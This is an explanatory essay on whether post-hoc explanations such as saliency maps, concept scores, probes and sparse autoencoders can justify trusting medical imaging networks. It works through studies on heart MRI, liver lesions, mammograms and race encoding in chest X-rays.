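# Can post-hoc explanations justify trusting a medical AI model's output?

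## What is a post-hoc explanation, and what would make trust in a medical network justified?

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's behaviour that a separate method produces after the model is trained. In medicine the model is usually a neural network, a program that uses millions of adjustable numbers called weights to turn an input, such as an X-ray, into an output, such as a score for pneumonia. Training automatically adjusts the weights until the outputs fit a large set of labelled examples. Nobody chooses the weights one by one or can find the grounds for a diagnosis by reading them. Hospitals already use such networks on routine X-rays, and doctors may reasonably ask why they should act on the outputs. Developers often answer with an explanation, but critics object that a convincing explanation can accompany a faulty model. The dispute is hard to follow without knowing what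 such an explanation contains and which of several meanings of "trust" is intended.

### From pixels to a yes or no

*CheXNet* (Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues, 2017) describes a network that estimates the probability of pneumonia from one frontal chest X-ray. The model is old but simple, and commercial products still have the same basic design.

Suppose a patient with a cough and a fever has an X-ray. The software shrinks the image to 224 by 224 pixels and adjusts its brightness values to the scale of ImageNet, the collection of photographs the network was first trained on. The image then passes through 121 layers. Most of these slide small filters across their input and record how strongly each filter's pattern is present at each location, producing grids of numbers called feature maps. Early maps tend to mark edges and textures, and later ones larger arrangements. In the standard version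 of this architecture, the final 1,024 feature maps have 7 by 7 cells each, and the network averages each map into a single number.

Those 1,024 averages are the representation: the numbers the network computes inside itself for this one X-ray, from which its last layer produces the output. The last layer does very little. It multiplies each average aₖ by a weight wₖ, adds up the products and a constant b, and squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1 with a function called the sigmoid:

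p = σ(Σₖ wₖaₖ + b), where σ(s) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

Suppose the patient's score is 0.40. Rajpurkar and colleagues call this number a probability, but we would have to check real patients to know whether four in ten people with that score have pneumonia.

Someone has to set a threshold to turn a score into a yes or a no. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Powered Chest X-Ray for Diagnosing Pulmonary Tuberculosis*, describe a Chinese product, JF CXR-1, whose manual calls for further tuberculosis tests when the score exceeds 0.35. The maker of another product, qXR, recommends a threshold of 0.5, according to *Detection of other pathologies when utilising computer-assisted digital solutions for TB screening*. Scores from different products are not on the same scale, but within any one product, changing the threshold can change the result. The patient's score of 0.40 is positive at a threshold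 of 0.35 and negative at 0.5, even though her lungs and the network are the same.

Three measures describe how well such a model sorts patients. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the model flags. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it does not flag. AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen person with the disease gets a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it. Lowering the threshold can raise sensitivity but usually lowers specificity, while AUC does not depend on the threshold. All three measures describe groups, but a doctor looking at one X-ray may want to know why this patient got a score of 0.40.

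### What each kind of explanation shows

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, distinguished transparency, where a person can follow how the model works, from post-hoc explanation, which may convey something useful without revealing that process. He pointed out that people explain their own decisions post hoc too, and that the way a person makes a decision may be distinct from the way she explains it.

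The commonest post-hoc explanation of an X-ray score is a saliency map, a heat map over the input that scores how much each part supposedly contributed to the output. For CheXNet the calculation is short. Take the feature maps fₖ as they were before averaging, and add them up with the last layer's own weights:

M = Σₖ wₖfₖ

The average of M over its 49 cells equals the sum the last layer computes, apart from the constant b. So the map shows how much each location contributes to the score before the sigmoid. The software then enlarges the grid to the size of the X-ray and colours it in, which is why the warm patches look smooth.

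Not every heat map is tied to the score in this way. Jiang and colleagues describe JF CXR-1 as producing the heat map and the score in two parallel branches, which share feature maps but have separate final layers. Other methods make a map by covering parts of the image in turn and recording how the score changes, or by calculating how sensitive the score is to each pixel. Some products show no map when the score is low. The software in *Impact of AI-assisted CXR analysis in detecting incidental lung nodules* draws one only above a preset score of 15 per cent, so there is no map to inspect when it misses a disease altogether.

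A map shows where the network responded, but not what it responded to there. *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025) defends explanations but grants that a doctor who recognises a kidney in a highlighted region cannot tell whether the model picked up the kidney or something spurious in the same place.

Concept scores are meant to supply the missing "what". The developer picks a concept that doctors use, such as an enlarged heart, and collects X-rays with and without it. A simple linear classifier then learns to separate the two groups by the numbers they produce inside the network. The direction at right angles to the boundary is the concept direction. The developer then calculates whether the pneumonia score would rise or fall if the internal numbers shifted slightly along that direction. *Transparency of Deep Neural Networks for Medical Image Analysis*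 (Salahuddin, Woodruff and colleagues, 2021) describes the best-known version, TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), whose score is the share of a class's images for which the output would rise. Finding the direction shows that the network encodes heart size, meaning that it can be read from the internal numbers better than chance. The score calculation shows how the output would respond to a shift along that direction.

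Another approach is to show the doctor similar training cases. The software compares the network's numerical representation of the patient's image with those of the training images and displays the closest matches, perhaps with their confirmed diagnoses. Lipton compares this to a doctor citing case studies to support a treatment. But Salahuddin and colleagues warn that images with similar representations don't always look alike to people. For example, two X-rays might match because they came from the same scanner.

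A counterfactual is an altered image that shows what would have to change in an X-ray for the model's output to change. One way to make it uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds the image from it. The method adjusts the code in the direction that raises the classifier's score, then rebuilds the image so that the doctor can see what has grown. In *Towards generating more interpretable counterfactuals via concept vectors*, Maksudov, Curran and Mileo (2025) instead found the direction in the autoencoder's code that corresponds to an enlarged heart. By adding or subtracting it, they made the heart in an X-ray larger or smaller. Because no classifier guides this change, the images show the concept but not whether a given classifier's score would change with it. Both methods depend on the image generator, which may draw changes that no real chest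 would show.

The last kind of explanation is a written reason, in which a second model produces a sentence such as "opacity at the left base, consistent with pneumonia". The obvious approach is to train this model on sentences by doctors, but *WeNLEX* (Rio-Torto, Cardoso and Teixeira, 2026) argues that this assumes the classifier works as the doctors do. The assumption fails most clearly when the classifier makes a mistake, since no doctor wrote a reason for that mistake. *WeNLEX* adds a check during training that turns the sentence back into an image, feeds that image to the classifier, and penalises the second model if the classifier's internal numbers and output differ from those for the original X-ray. The explanation is post-hoc if the classifier stays frozen during this training, but it becomes part of the model's design if the two models train together.

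Most of these explanations are local, meaning they concern one output. The heat map for this patient may not apply to the next one, and Lipton notes that with some methods, moving a single pixel can give a very different map. A global explanation concerns the whole model, or at least a whole class of its outputs. TCAV gives this kind of explanation by counting over many images. Neither kind can replace the other, because a network's pneumonia score might rise with lung opacity in general and yet depend on something else for the patient with the cough.

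### Faithful and plausible explanations

Suppose a hospital stamps a tag in the corner of X-rays from its emergency ward, where pneumonia is common. A network could learn the tag as a shortcut, which is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no stable medical link to the disease. Suppose the network then gives an X-ray a high score because of the tag. A heat map that highlights the corner would be faithful because it correctly shows what the score depended on, though any doctor would find it odd. If the map highlighted the left lung instead, it would be plausible, because it would look right to a clinician, but it would wrongly show that the score depended on the lung.

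Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, a paper on language software, argued for keeping faithfulness and plausibility separate. They argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful by looking at it, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. A doctor's approval measures plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg also treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. An explanation simplifies the model, so it will be inaccurate for some inputs, and the practical question is whether it is faithful enough for a given model, task and type of case.

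Even a perfectly faithful explanation describes the model, not the patient. CHAI's *Causality in Explainable AI*, a blog post for clinicians from a British research hub, gives the example of a system that marks a patient as at risk of sepsis, with low blood pressure as the leading factor. The explanation shows only that the blood pressure reading raised the model's score. It doesn't establish that sepsis lowered the patient's blood pressure, though it may have.

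### Three decisions that "trust" covers

Asking whether to trust a medical model can mean asking about any of three decisions, and they fall to different people at different times.

A hospital decides whether to adopt the model and what role to give it, and that decision affects thousands of future patients. Jiang and colleagues describe several roles. The model can work alone. It can run beside a radiologist, with a positive result if either of them flags the X-ray, or only if both do. Or it can sort the X-rays first, so that radiologists read only the flagged ones and never see those with low scores.

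A doctor has to decide whether to rely on a particular output for a particular patient. The model's overall performance figures are relevant to that decision, but they don't show which outputs are wrong. A model with a sensitivity of 90 per cent misses one in ten people with the disease, and that figure doesn't show whether this patient is one of them.

The doctor may also override the output, which means acting against it, not just ignoring the score and reading the X-ray as though the software were absent. To override it, she needs some reason to think it is wrong. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020) similarly distinguishes distrust, which includes a belief that the system may fail, from the mere absence of trust. An explanation might give the doctor a reason to think the output is wrong. Cinà and colleagues imagine one that shows the model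 counted certain laboratory results as harmless when the clinician finds them worrying.

### Feeling trust and having grounds for it

Trust is a user's attitude, which may or may not reflect whether the system is trustworthy. Jacovi, Miller and colleagues call trust warranted when the system's trustworthiness causes it. Their proposed test is to secretly make the model worse and see whether the user's trust falls. In their example, trust based on a polished interface fails this test. Good interfaces and good models often go together, since both cost money, but a doctor whose confidence comes from the interface would stay just as confident if someone swapped in a worse network. Her trust is unwarranted even if the model happens to be excellent, because she is right only by luck.

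Justified reliance, a related but separate idea, means acting on an output when the available evidence makes it likely enough to be correct for the decision at hand. It doesn't depend on how the doctor feels about the output. It does depend on the decision, because some errors do more harm than others. A score just above 0.35 may be enough to justify sending a patient for a tuberculosis test but not nearly enough to justify starting months of drug treatment. A bad outcome doesn't prove that the reliance was unjustified, because good evidence is sometimes misleading. Overreliance is the narrower fault of following a wrong output when the clinician could have known it was wrong.

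Jacovi, Miller and colleagues name two sources of justified trust in a model, and both resemble ways that people judge doctors. A doctor may earn trust by citing respectable studies for her claims, or by a long record of correct diagnoses. A model's record is its performance in tests, which justifies trust only to the extent that the test cases resemble future patients. This is why external validation tests the finished model on patients from places or times that supplied none of its training data. The counterpart of citing studies is showing how the model reaches its outputs. For this source, Jacovi, Miller and colleagues require that the user understand the process the model really follows, and that this process match what the user has reason to expect of a sound one. Post-hoc explanations are an attempt to meet those conditions, and so is the claim that a network deserves trust because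 its representation carries factors that doctors recognise.

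## Why might finding clinical factors inside a network be a reason to trust it?

A network that detected heart disease from weak pumping would seem a better bet than one that detected it from a hospital tag. Damaged hearts tend to pump weakly everywhere, but the tag means nothing in the next hospital. Developers who look for clinical factors inside a network are relying on this difference. In its strongest form, their argument has five steps:

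1. Medical research has shown that certain factors bear on the disease.
2. The network encodes those factors.
3. Its output depends on them in the way doctors would expect.
4. Its output depends on little else.
5. So its outputs should be about as accurate on new patients as they were in testing.

The first four steps are premises and the fifth is the conclusion. If the premises were true, a hospital could expect good results before anyone had tested the network there. That would be useful because an external validation covers only the places that took part in it.

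Encoding is a necessary premise, since an output can't depend on information the network has lost, but it is a weak one, because a network can encode a factor without using it. The argument depends mostly on steps 3 and 4. Step 4 is easy to forget, but a network could respond to weak pumping exactly as a cardiologist would and still get most of its score from the tag.

### A heart classifier, worked through

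In *Global and Local Interpretability for Cardiac MRI Classification*, Clough, Oksuz and colleagues (2019) trained a network to detect coronary artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries that feed the heart muscle. They used MRI scans of the beating heart from UK Biobank, which collects health data from British volunteers for research. Of the 10,816 people in the final dataset, 778 had a diagnosis of the disease or of a past heart attack in their records. The researchers trained the network on 5,316 people and tested it on 500, of whom 70 had the disease. They kept the other 5,000, all without the disease, for the analysis of concepts.

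The network receives outlines of the heart's chambers and muscle, which another program traces from MRI images. The outlines cover three slices of the heart at 50 moments in one heartbeat. An autoencoder compresses each moment into 128 numbers, and a classifier turns the whole sequence into a disease score. The AUC was 0.78. A version that used the raw images reached 0.81, but its reconstructed hearts were too blurry to interpret, so the researchers kept the outlines.

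The same outlines show how much blood the left ventricle, the heart's main pumping chamber, holds at each moment. From this the researchers calculated five measures that cardiologists already use. Ejection fraction is the share of its blood that the ventricle pumps out in one beat. Peak ejection rate and peak filling rate are the fastest speeds at which it empties and fills. Atrial peak filling rate is the fastest speed during the last part of filling, when the atrium, the chamber above, contracts. The fifth measure is how unevenly the muscle wall thickens as it contracts.

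To find the concept direction for low peak filling rate, Clough and colleagues selected the 1,000 people with the lowest rates and the 1,000 with the highest from the 5,000. They ran all 2,000 through the trained network and recorded the 64 numbers, z, that one of its later layers produced for each person. They then fitted a linear classifier, choosing weights w and a constant b to make w·z + b positive for the low group and negative for the high group. The weights w, which point towards the low group, give the concept direction, v.

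The score for one patient combines this direction with the gradient of the network's output:

S = ∇h(z) · v

h is the disease output before the sigmoid. The gradient ∇h(z) lists how fast h would rise as each of the 64 numbers increased. The dot product multiplies the direction and the gradient entry by entry and adds the results. If the layer had only two numbers, the direction was (0.6, 0.8) and the gradient for one patient was (0.5, −0.1), the score would be 0.30 − 0.08 = 0.22. The score is positive, so a tiny shift of this patient's internal numbers towards "low filling rate" would raise the disease output.

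Clough and colleagues calculated this score for each of the 500 test cases:

| Concept | Test cases with a positive score | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Low peak filling rate | 99.6% | 0.1560 |
| Low peak ejection rate | 88.8% | 0.0770 |
| Low ejection fraction | 78.2% | 0.0417 |
| Uneven wall thickening | 63.4% | 0.0156 |
| Low atrial peak filling rate | 58.2% | 0.0048 |

A measure with no bearing on the output should have an average score of zero. Low peak filling rate scored positive in 498 of the 500 cases, and the researchers concluded that ejection and filling rates influence the network's output. The result for ejection fraction was less consistent, since in 109 cases a shift towards weaker pumping would not have raised the disease output. A cardiologist would not expect this, because weak pumping is a familiar sign of heart trouble.

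Step 1 of the argument comes from cardiology, and the study can fairly assume it. Step 2 is very likely true, because the researchers calculated the measures from the same outlines that the network receives. They don't report how accurately the linear classifier separated the two groups, but when they shifted the network's internal numbers for one patient along the direction for low peak ejection rate and decoded the result, the heart's contraction visibly changed.

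The scores are some evidence for step 3. But the paper has no comparison with random directions, so a reader can't tell how unusual 99.6 per cent is. Concept scores can also mislead in other ways.

The design partly supports step 4. Outlines contain no hospital tags and little of a scanner's characteristic texture, so the network can't learn those shortcuts directly. But they still contain the heart's size and shape, which could reflect a person's age, sex or build. The scores cover only five chosen concepts, so they can't reveal influences that nobody chose to test. The researchers also didn't measure how much of the output the five concepts explain together.

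The researchers didn't test step 5. The paper reports no external validation, and all 500 test cases came from the same collection as the training data. They also excluded people without a coronary diagnosis who had other serious heart conditions, such as valve disorders and heart failure, because some might have had undiagnosed coronary disease or very similar symptoms. That is a sensible way to get clean labels, but it exposes a gap in the argument. Failing hearts pump weakly for many reasons, so weak pumping would be a much poorer guide to coronary disease in a cardiology clinic full of the patients this study left out. The network could satisfy steps 2 to 4 and still do badly there. The link between factor and disease in step 1 therefore has to hold for the patients the hospital will actually see.

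### Liver lesions and pacemakers

In *Deep learning for liver tumor diagnosis part II* (2019), Wang, Hamm and colleagues studied a network that sorts liver lesions on MRI into six types. On the same test cases, the network averaged 90 per cent sensitivity and 98 per cent specificity, against 82.5 and 96.5 per cent for radiologists, according to the review *Technological Advancements in Interventional Oncology*. Wang and colleagues labelled some lesions of each type with up to four imaging features that radiologists look for, such as arterial phase hyperenhancement, in which the lesion lights up soon after contrast dye is injected. They then examined the patterns of activity that each feature produced inside the trained network, and used those patterns to infer which features were present in 60 test lesions.

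*Diagnostic Applications of Artificial Intelligence in Liver Diseases*, another review, reports that this method had a sensitivity of 82.9 per cent and a positive predictive value of 76.5 per cent. The method found about five in six of the features that expert readers had marked, but the readers had not marked about one in four of the features it reported. For arterial phase hyperenhancement, the positive predictive value was above 90 per cent.

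These figures are good evidence for step 2. The European Society of Radiology's *Taking artificial intelligence out of the black box*, a summary for radiologists, goes further, claiming that the inner layers show which features the network used to reach its decision. Wang and colleagues gave each feature a relevance score intended to measure its contribution to the diagnosis, but agreement with expert readers about which features are on the scan can't show that these scores are correct. The lesions also had imaging features typical of their type, so the study reveals little about the difficult cases where a radiologist might want help.

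Researchers can also train a network to represent clinical factors. In *Interpretable Deep Models for Cardiac Resynchronisation Therapy Response Prediction*, Puyol-Antón, Chen and colleagues (2020) studied 73 patients who received a pacemaker that coordinates the heart's contraction. About 30 per cent of patients who qualify for this treatment under current guidelines don't respond to it. Cardiologists know that response is more common in patients with septal flash, a quick inward and outward movement of the wall between the ventricles at the start of a beat. The researchers trained the network to predict response from its full 128-number code and, at the same time, to predict septal flash from the first 64 numbers. This makes the explanation partly built in rather than purely post hoc.

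The network identified septal flash with a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of 80.2 per cent. Its balanced accuracy for predicting response to treatment was 86.4 per cent, compared with 92.5 per cent for a plain network without the autoencoder's reconstruction step or the septal flash training. The researchers call the performance similar. With 73 patients and a p-value of 0.06, the drop could be due to chance, but it could equally be a real loss of accuracy from making the network explainable.

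The patient counts in the paper allow a rough check of step 4. Septal flash was present in 27 of the 47 patients who responded and in 10 of the 26 who didn't. Predicting response only in patients with septal flash would therefore have given a balanced accuracy of about 60 per cent. The network did far better, so most of its success must come from other features of the heart's motion or shape. Those features may be medically sound predictors. All the results come from cross-validation, in which the researchers repeatedly trained the network on four fifths of the patients and tested it on the remaining fifth. They didn't test it on patients from outside the group.

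### Sparse autoencoders

A concept direction can only be used to find a concept that someone has already thought to look for. Janik, Dodd and colleagues (2021), who regard Clough and colleagues' study as a success, tried to remove this limit in *Interpretability of a Deep Learning Model in the Application of Cardiac MRI*. They cut heart images into patches, grouped the patches that a network represented in similar ways, and fitted a direction separating each chosen group from random patches. Most work from 2025 and 2026 has the same aim but uses sparse autoencoders.

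The tool addresses an awkward fact about networks, which is that a single internal number often responds to several unrelated things. One number might rise for fluid around the lung, for a pacemaker and for a rotated patient. A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that rewrites the representation x as a much longer list of numbers f, called features, nearly all of which are zero for any one image. It then rebuilds x from f. Training minimises

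‖x̂ − x‖² + λ Σᵢ |fᵢ|

where x̂ is the rebuilt representation. The first term penalises a poor reconstruction. The second penalises the total size of the features, and λ sets how heavily. Some versions drop the second term and simply keep the largest few features. Since only a few features can be active at once, each has to account for something fairly specific, and the hope is that it will be something a doctor can name. A person or another model then looks at the images that activate a feature most strongly and gives it a label. No step of this procedure guarantees that the features will make clinical sense.

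The method is post hoc because it leaves the original network unchanged. But it doesn't necessarily test whether the network uses the features it finds. To test that, a researcher has to alter a feature, pass the altered numbers through the rest of the original network and see what happens to the output. Several of the recent papers don't run this test.

Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, applied sparse autoencoders to two networks, using 909,873 CT and MRI images. As a control, they also tested a copy of one network with random weights. In some settings the autoencoder could reconstruct the random network's outputs almost as well as the trained network's. But the random network's outputs were poor at identifying anatomy, with an AUC of at most 0.65 against 0.91 for the trained network's. So good reconstruction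 is no evidence that the features mean anything. The trained networks' features did seem to have meanings. A language model described 100 of the most coherent features for each network, and in a separate run it had to pick the right description out of five. It was right for 83 features of one network and 70 of the other, compared with 20 expected from guessing. No doctor checked the labels, and the scans excluded disease. The study shows that the networks encode anatomy and scan type, but it doesn't test whether they use that information.

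Diseases do appear among the features in *MedSAE* (Renzulli, Lepoutre and colleagues, 2025), which studied MedCLIP, a network trained on chest X-rays and their reports. A language model again named the features, and was then tested on whether it could use each name to tell images that activate the feature from images that don't. It was right more than 70 per cent of the time for 21 features, but for only two of MedCLIP's original internal numbers. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time and the best feature reached 82, so the names describe the features only roughly.

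Some of the names also combine a disease with hospital equipment, such as "Cardiac device placement and associated pulmonary edema". A classifier that used this feature to detect fluid in the lungs might be relying on the device as a shortcut, even though the feature's name sounds clinically plausible. Renzulli and colleagues show only that the network encodes the feature, not how a classifier uses it.

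In *CXR-LanIC*, Tang, Zhong and colleagues (2025) started with a network trained to diagnose five chest conditions, reasonably expecting its features to be closer to the decisions doctors care about. They extracted about 5,000 patterns and classed 500 of them as image artefacts. But the tool that finds the patterns reads the radiologist's report along with the X-ray, so a pattern may partly reflect the radiologist's words. The researchers then trained a new, simpler classifier on the patterns. Its weights show how it reaches its own outputs but can't show what the original network used. When the paper appeared, the researchers had planned but not yet carried out the naming of the patterns and the checks by radiologists.

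Nooralahzadeh, Bogensperger and colleagues (2026) make a stronger claim about causes in *Sparse Concept Channels in Frozen 3D CT Vision Encoders*, a related study that didn't use a sparse autoencoder. They found that about ten of a network's 1,152 internal numbers were enough to detect each of 18 findings on chest CT. When they set a finding's ten numbers to zero, its detection score fell about 20 times as much as the scores for other findings, which they call causality. But the score came from a detector they had built to read those numbers, so removing them was almost bound to lower it. The test didn't involve the network's own output, so this too is evidence of encoding.

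Another of their results bears on step 5. The detectors had an average AUC of 0.80 on scans from the collection the researchers had used to build them, and 0.69 on scans from another institution. Differences in labelling between the two collections may explain part of the drop. Still, the argument's assumption that a network will recognise the clinical factors as well in a new hospital as in the old one seems doubtful here.

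### Studies that change the features

Three studies do alter the features and follow the effect through to the output.

The first study, *Mammo-SAE* (Nakka, 2025), took a network that detects suspicious calcifications and masses on mammograms and rewrote its last internal layer as 16,384 features. It ranked the features twice, by their average activity in images with the finding and in images without it. Switching off all but about the top ten features from each ranking nearly preserved the original AUC in several cases. Switching off more than ten of the top features and keeping the rest made the AUC fall sharply. This is evidence that the network uses these features, because the altered numbers went on to the classifier that produces its output.

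It is less clear that the classifier uses what a radiologist would want it to use. For calcifications, seven of the ten top features responded strongly inside the area that experts had marked. For masses, the match was weak, and some influential features responded to the background. Nakka concludes that the network partly relies on irrelevant regions. He gives the example of a background feature that stays active whether or not the image shows calcifications. If that feature has much the same value in every image, it would do little to rank one image above another. He also switched features off in groups, so the experiment doesn't isolate this feature's effect. Still, the general finding, which came from the same analysis that supported step 3, counts against step 4.

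*Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues, 2025) examined MAIRA-2, a Microsoft model that drafts reports on chest X-rays. Of its 16,384 features, only 288, or 1.8 per cent, had a description that reliably predicted when the feature would be active. For 46 per cent, the description did worse than chance. The features with reliable descriptions included ones for chest tubes, a twisted or calcified aorta, and the use of the word "however" in the findings. The "however" feature shows that a model trained on reports learns the habits of the people who write them as well as the signs of disease.

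The researchers then strengthened or weakened selected features while the model wrote, and a language model compared the new reports with the originals. Sometimes only the intended finding changed. In other cases, unrelated findings changed as well or instead, or nothing changed. The researchers call this "mixed success". Under this report's definition, a model uses a factor only if changing the factor's encoding changes the output while the rest stays fixed, so only the cases where the intended finding alone changed fully count as use.

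The most ambitious test so far used microscope slides of tumours. In *SCALE*, Qin, Liu-Swetz and colleagues (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder on 141 million tissue tiles from 32 groups of cancer cases. To test a classifier, they shifted the features of selected tiles towards those typical of another diagnosis, used an image generator to redraw the tiles with the new features, and ran the same classifier on the redrawn tiles. On 134 slides, its output generally moved towards the new diagnosis as they changed more of the tissue. In colon tissue, redrawing about 6 per cent of the tiles raised the tumour probability from a normal level to nearly 1. It was much harder to turn a throat or mouth cancer without papillomavirus into one with it, and the probability reached only about 0.7 after they had redrawn every tile.

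These results show that the classifiers use something in the redrawn tissue, which six pathologists generally found more believable than tissue redrawn by rival methods. When Qin and colleagues changed a single feature, the generator often produced artefacts or unintended changes, so they shifted a whole typical pattern of features instead. This produces better images but makes it harder to tell what the classifiers use, because any part of the pattern could be responsible for a change in the output.

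### What an incomplete argument is still good for

None of these studies establishes all four premises, and step 4 is the weakest throughout. Proponents can accept this and still claim real gains.

The simplest reason is that clinical factors let a developer check the network against medical knowledge. If a network's disease score fell as the heart pumped more weakly, it would need investigating before anyone used it, whatever its AUC. Passing this check proves much less than failing it would, but a developer can run it early and with little effort. In Clough and colleagues' study, the 109 cases with the unexpected result for ejection fraction are an obvious place to start. In Qin and colleagues' prostate slides, redrawing about 1 per cent of the tissue was enough to raise the predicted probability of the most aggressive growth pattern above 0.9, and a pathologist could judge whether so small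 an area should determine the result.

An unexpected feature inside a network may sometimes reflect something unknown about the disease rather than a fault in the network. Clough and colleagues suggest that their method could point to signs that a human reader had missed or disregarded. Puyol-Antón and colleagues left half of their network's code out of the septal flash training so that they could later search it for unknown predictors of response. *Glyph* (2026) applies sparse autoencoders to scans, reports and laboratory results together, with the explicit aim of scientific discovery. Encoding may be enough for this purpose, because a researcher who finds an unfamiliar feature linked to a disease can test the link on patients without settling whether any classifier used the feature.

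The remaining benefit is a shared vocabulary. Radiologists already describe liver lesions in the standard terms of LI-RADS, the Liver Imaging Reporting and Data System, and the European Society of Radiology hopes that systems like Wang and colleagues' could work with it. A radiologist can check a term like "arterial phase hyperenhancement" by looking at whether the lesion lights up on the scan, which she can't do with the 300th number in a layer. If the lesion doesn't light up, she has found a mistake in the explanation and perhaps in the diagnosis. If it does, the explanation matches the scan, but she still doesn't know whether the diagnosis depended on that feature.

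## Does a network use the clinical information it encodes?

To check whether a network encodes a clinical factor, developers normally train a probe, a small model that predicts the factor from the frozen network's representation. A probe can't show whether the network uses the factor.

To probe a pneumonia network for heart size, a developer runs several thousand X-rays through it and stores the 1,024 numbers that reach the last layer for each one. She then trains a new last layer to predict heart size from those numbers, leaving the rest of the network's weights unchanged. If the new layer predicts heart size better than chance on X-rays it wasn't trained on, the network encodes heart size.

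But training adjusted the new layer's own weights to bring out heart size. The pneumonia score came from the old layer, which the developer removed before she measured anything. She has learned only that information about heart size was available to the old layer.

### Coloured shapes

*Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the difficulty with coloured shapes. Each item is a cross or a circle, and is blue or orange. A network has to name the colour, and we want to know whether it uses the shape.

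Suppose first that colour depends only on one number, x₁, and shape only on another, x₂. A network that has learned to name colours needs only x₁. A probe for shape then does no better than guessing, and we can conclude that shape does not affect the output.

The two tasks may instead use the same two numbers but weight them differently. Suppose an item is blue when x₁ + x₂ is positive and a cross when x₁ − x₂ is positive. The item (3, 1) is a blue cross, with a colour score of 4 and a shape score of 2. Changing it to (1, 3) makes it a blue circle, because the shape score falls to −2 while the colour score stays at 4. The colour output does not depend on shape, yet a probe for shape still gets every item right because it can learn the weights 1 and −1.

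Finally, both the features and the outputs may be entangled. If every cross is blue and every circle is orange, the sum x₁ + x₂ separates the shapes as well as the colours, and a network that classifies colours may be relying on shape. Here too, a probe for shape classifies every item's shape correctly.

A probe would therefore be perfectly accurate whether the network ignored shape or depended on it, so a better probe wouldn't help. The colour output follows x₁ + x₂ in both cases, but the direction that separates crosses from circles differs. The probe's accuracy can't show how that direction relates to the colour output, because the probe leaves that output out. The concept score in Clough and colleagues' heart study at least includes the network's original output. It is the dot product of that output's gradient and the concept direction. Here that gives (1, 1) · (1, −1) = 0 when the tasks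 only share features and (1, 1) · (1, 1) = 2 when they are entangled, though real networks rarely separate the two cases this clearly.

### Reading race from chest X-rays

Race was the factor that concerned Glocker and colleagues. In *Reading Race*, Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021) had trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images, which radiologists can't do. The AUC was between 0.96 and 0.99 on three large collections of chest X-rays. The researchers couldn't work out what the networks were detecting. Body mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of at most 0.55, and disease labels alone with at most 0.61. Dimming the brightest parts of the image, which removes information about bone density, made little difference. Networks given only one ninth of the X-ray often did nearly as well as those given all of it.

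Those networks were trained to predict race. Hospitals have more reason to care about networks trained for other tasks, so Banerjee and colleagues also trained one to detect disease, froze it, and trained a new last layer to predict race. The AUC was 0.80 for Asian patients, 0.86 for Black patients and 0.84 for White patients. They concluded that networks will probably learn unintended cues about race and then rely on them when making a diagnosis.

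Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) published the study in a medical journal as *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*. The journal version of the shapes-and-colours paper is Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*. It states its conclusion more mildly, as a risk that networks will use such cues.

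The coloured shapes example shows that we can't safely conclude a network uses race in its diagnosis just because a new layer can read race from it. The possibility is still worth taking seriously, because a radiologist looking at the same X-rays would have no way of noticing if the network misclassified Black patients because of their race.

### The same probe on four networks

Glocker and colleagues repeated the race test on 127,118 chest X-rays from 42,884 patients. They probed a network that had learned to detect 14 conditions from all the patients in the training set, and another that had learned the same task from White patients only. For comparison, they also probed a network that had learned only from everyday photographs and one with random weights that had learned nothing at all. The table gives the AUC for picking out each group from the other two:

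| Network | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease detection, all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Disease detection, White patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Everyday photographs | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Random weights | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The photograph network was never trained on X-rays, so it can't have learned anything about race and disease. Yet the probe predicted race from its features almost exactly as well as from those of the disease network. Features learned for sorting photographs are evidently varied enough for a new layer to predict race from them. Even a network with random weights preserves some of the information in an image. If a factor counts as encoded whenever a probe can predict it better than chance, the random network encodes race too, so a network can encode a factor without having learned anything about it.

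Probes for sex gave the same picture, with an AUC above 0.90 for the photograph network as well as for the disease networks.

Glocker and colleagues conclude that a positive probe is necessary but not sufficient to show that a network uses a factor. They compare the probe to a diagnostic test with a sensitivity of 100 per cent and an unknown specificity. The specificity appears to be poor, because their table shows positive probe results for two networks that had no disease-detection training.

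They also looked for more direct signs that the disease network used race. A network trained to predict disease, race and sex together predicted race with an average AUC about 0.17 higher than the probe's, so race was much harder to read from the ordinary disease network than it could have been. The largest differences between patients in the disease network's representation corresponded to disease, with no obvious pattern by race or sex.

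But statistical tests did link being Black to the network's output for pleural effusion, which is fluid around the lungs. After the researchers rebalanced the test set so that the racial groups had similar ages and rates of disease, the network still detected effusion less well in Black patients. This could be because the network used race or because the labels for those patients were less accurate. Glocker and colleagues found no strong evidence that the network used race, but warned that their methods could miss a weak effect.

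### Evidence of bias or evidence of soundness?

*Reading Race* and the argument from clinical factors draw opposite conclusions from the same kind of result. Encoding looks like a sign of bias when the factor is race, but like a sign that the network is medically sound when the factor is ejection fraction or a lesion's response to contrast dye. Both conclusions assume that the network uses what it encodes. Anyone who rejects the first conclusion because of the random network must accept the same objection to the second.

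Finding that race can be read from a network is still a good reason to start an investigation, because the possible harm is serious and hard to see, but finding that ejection fraction can be read from a network is not a good reason to stop investigating.

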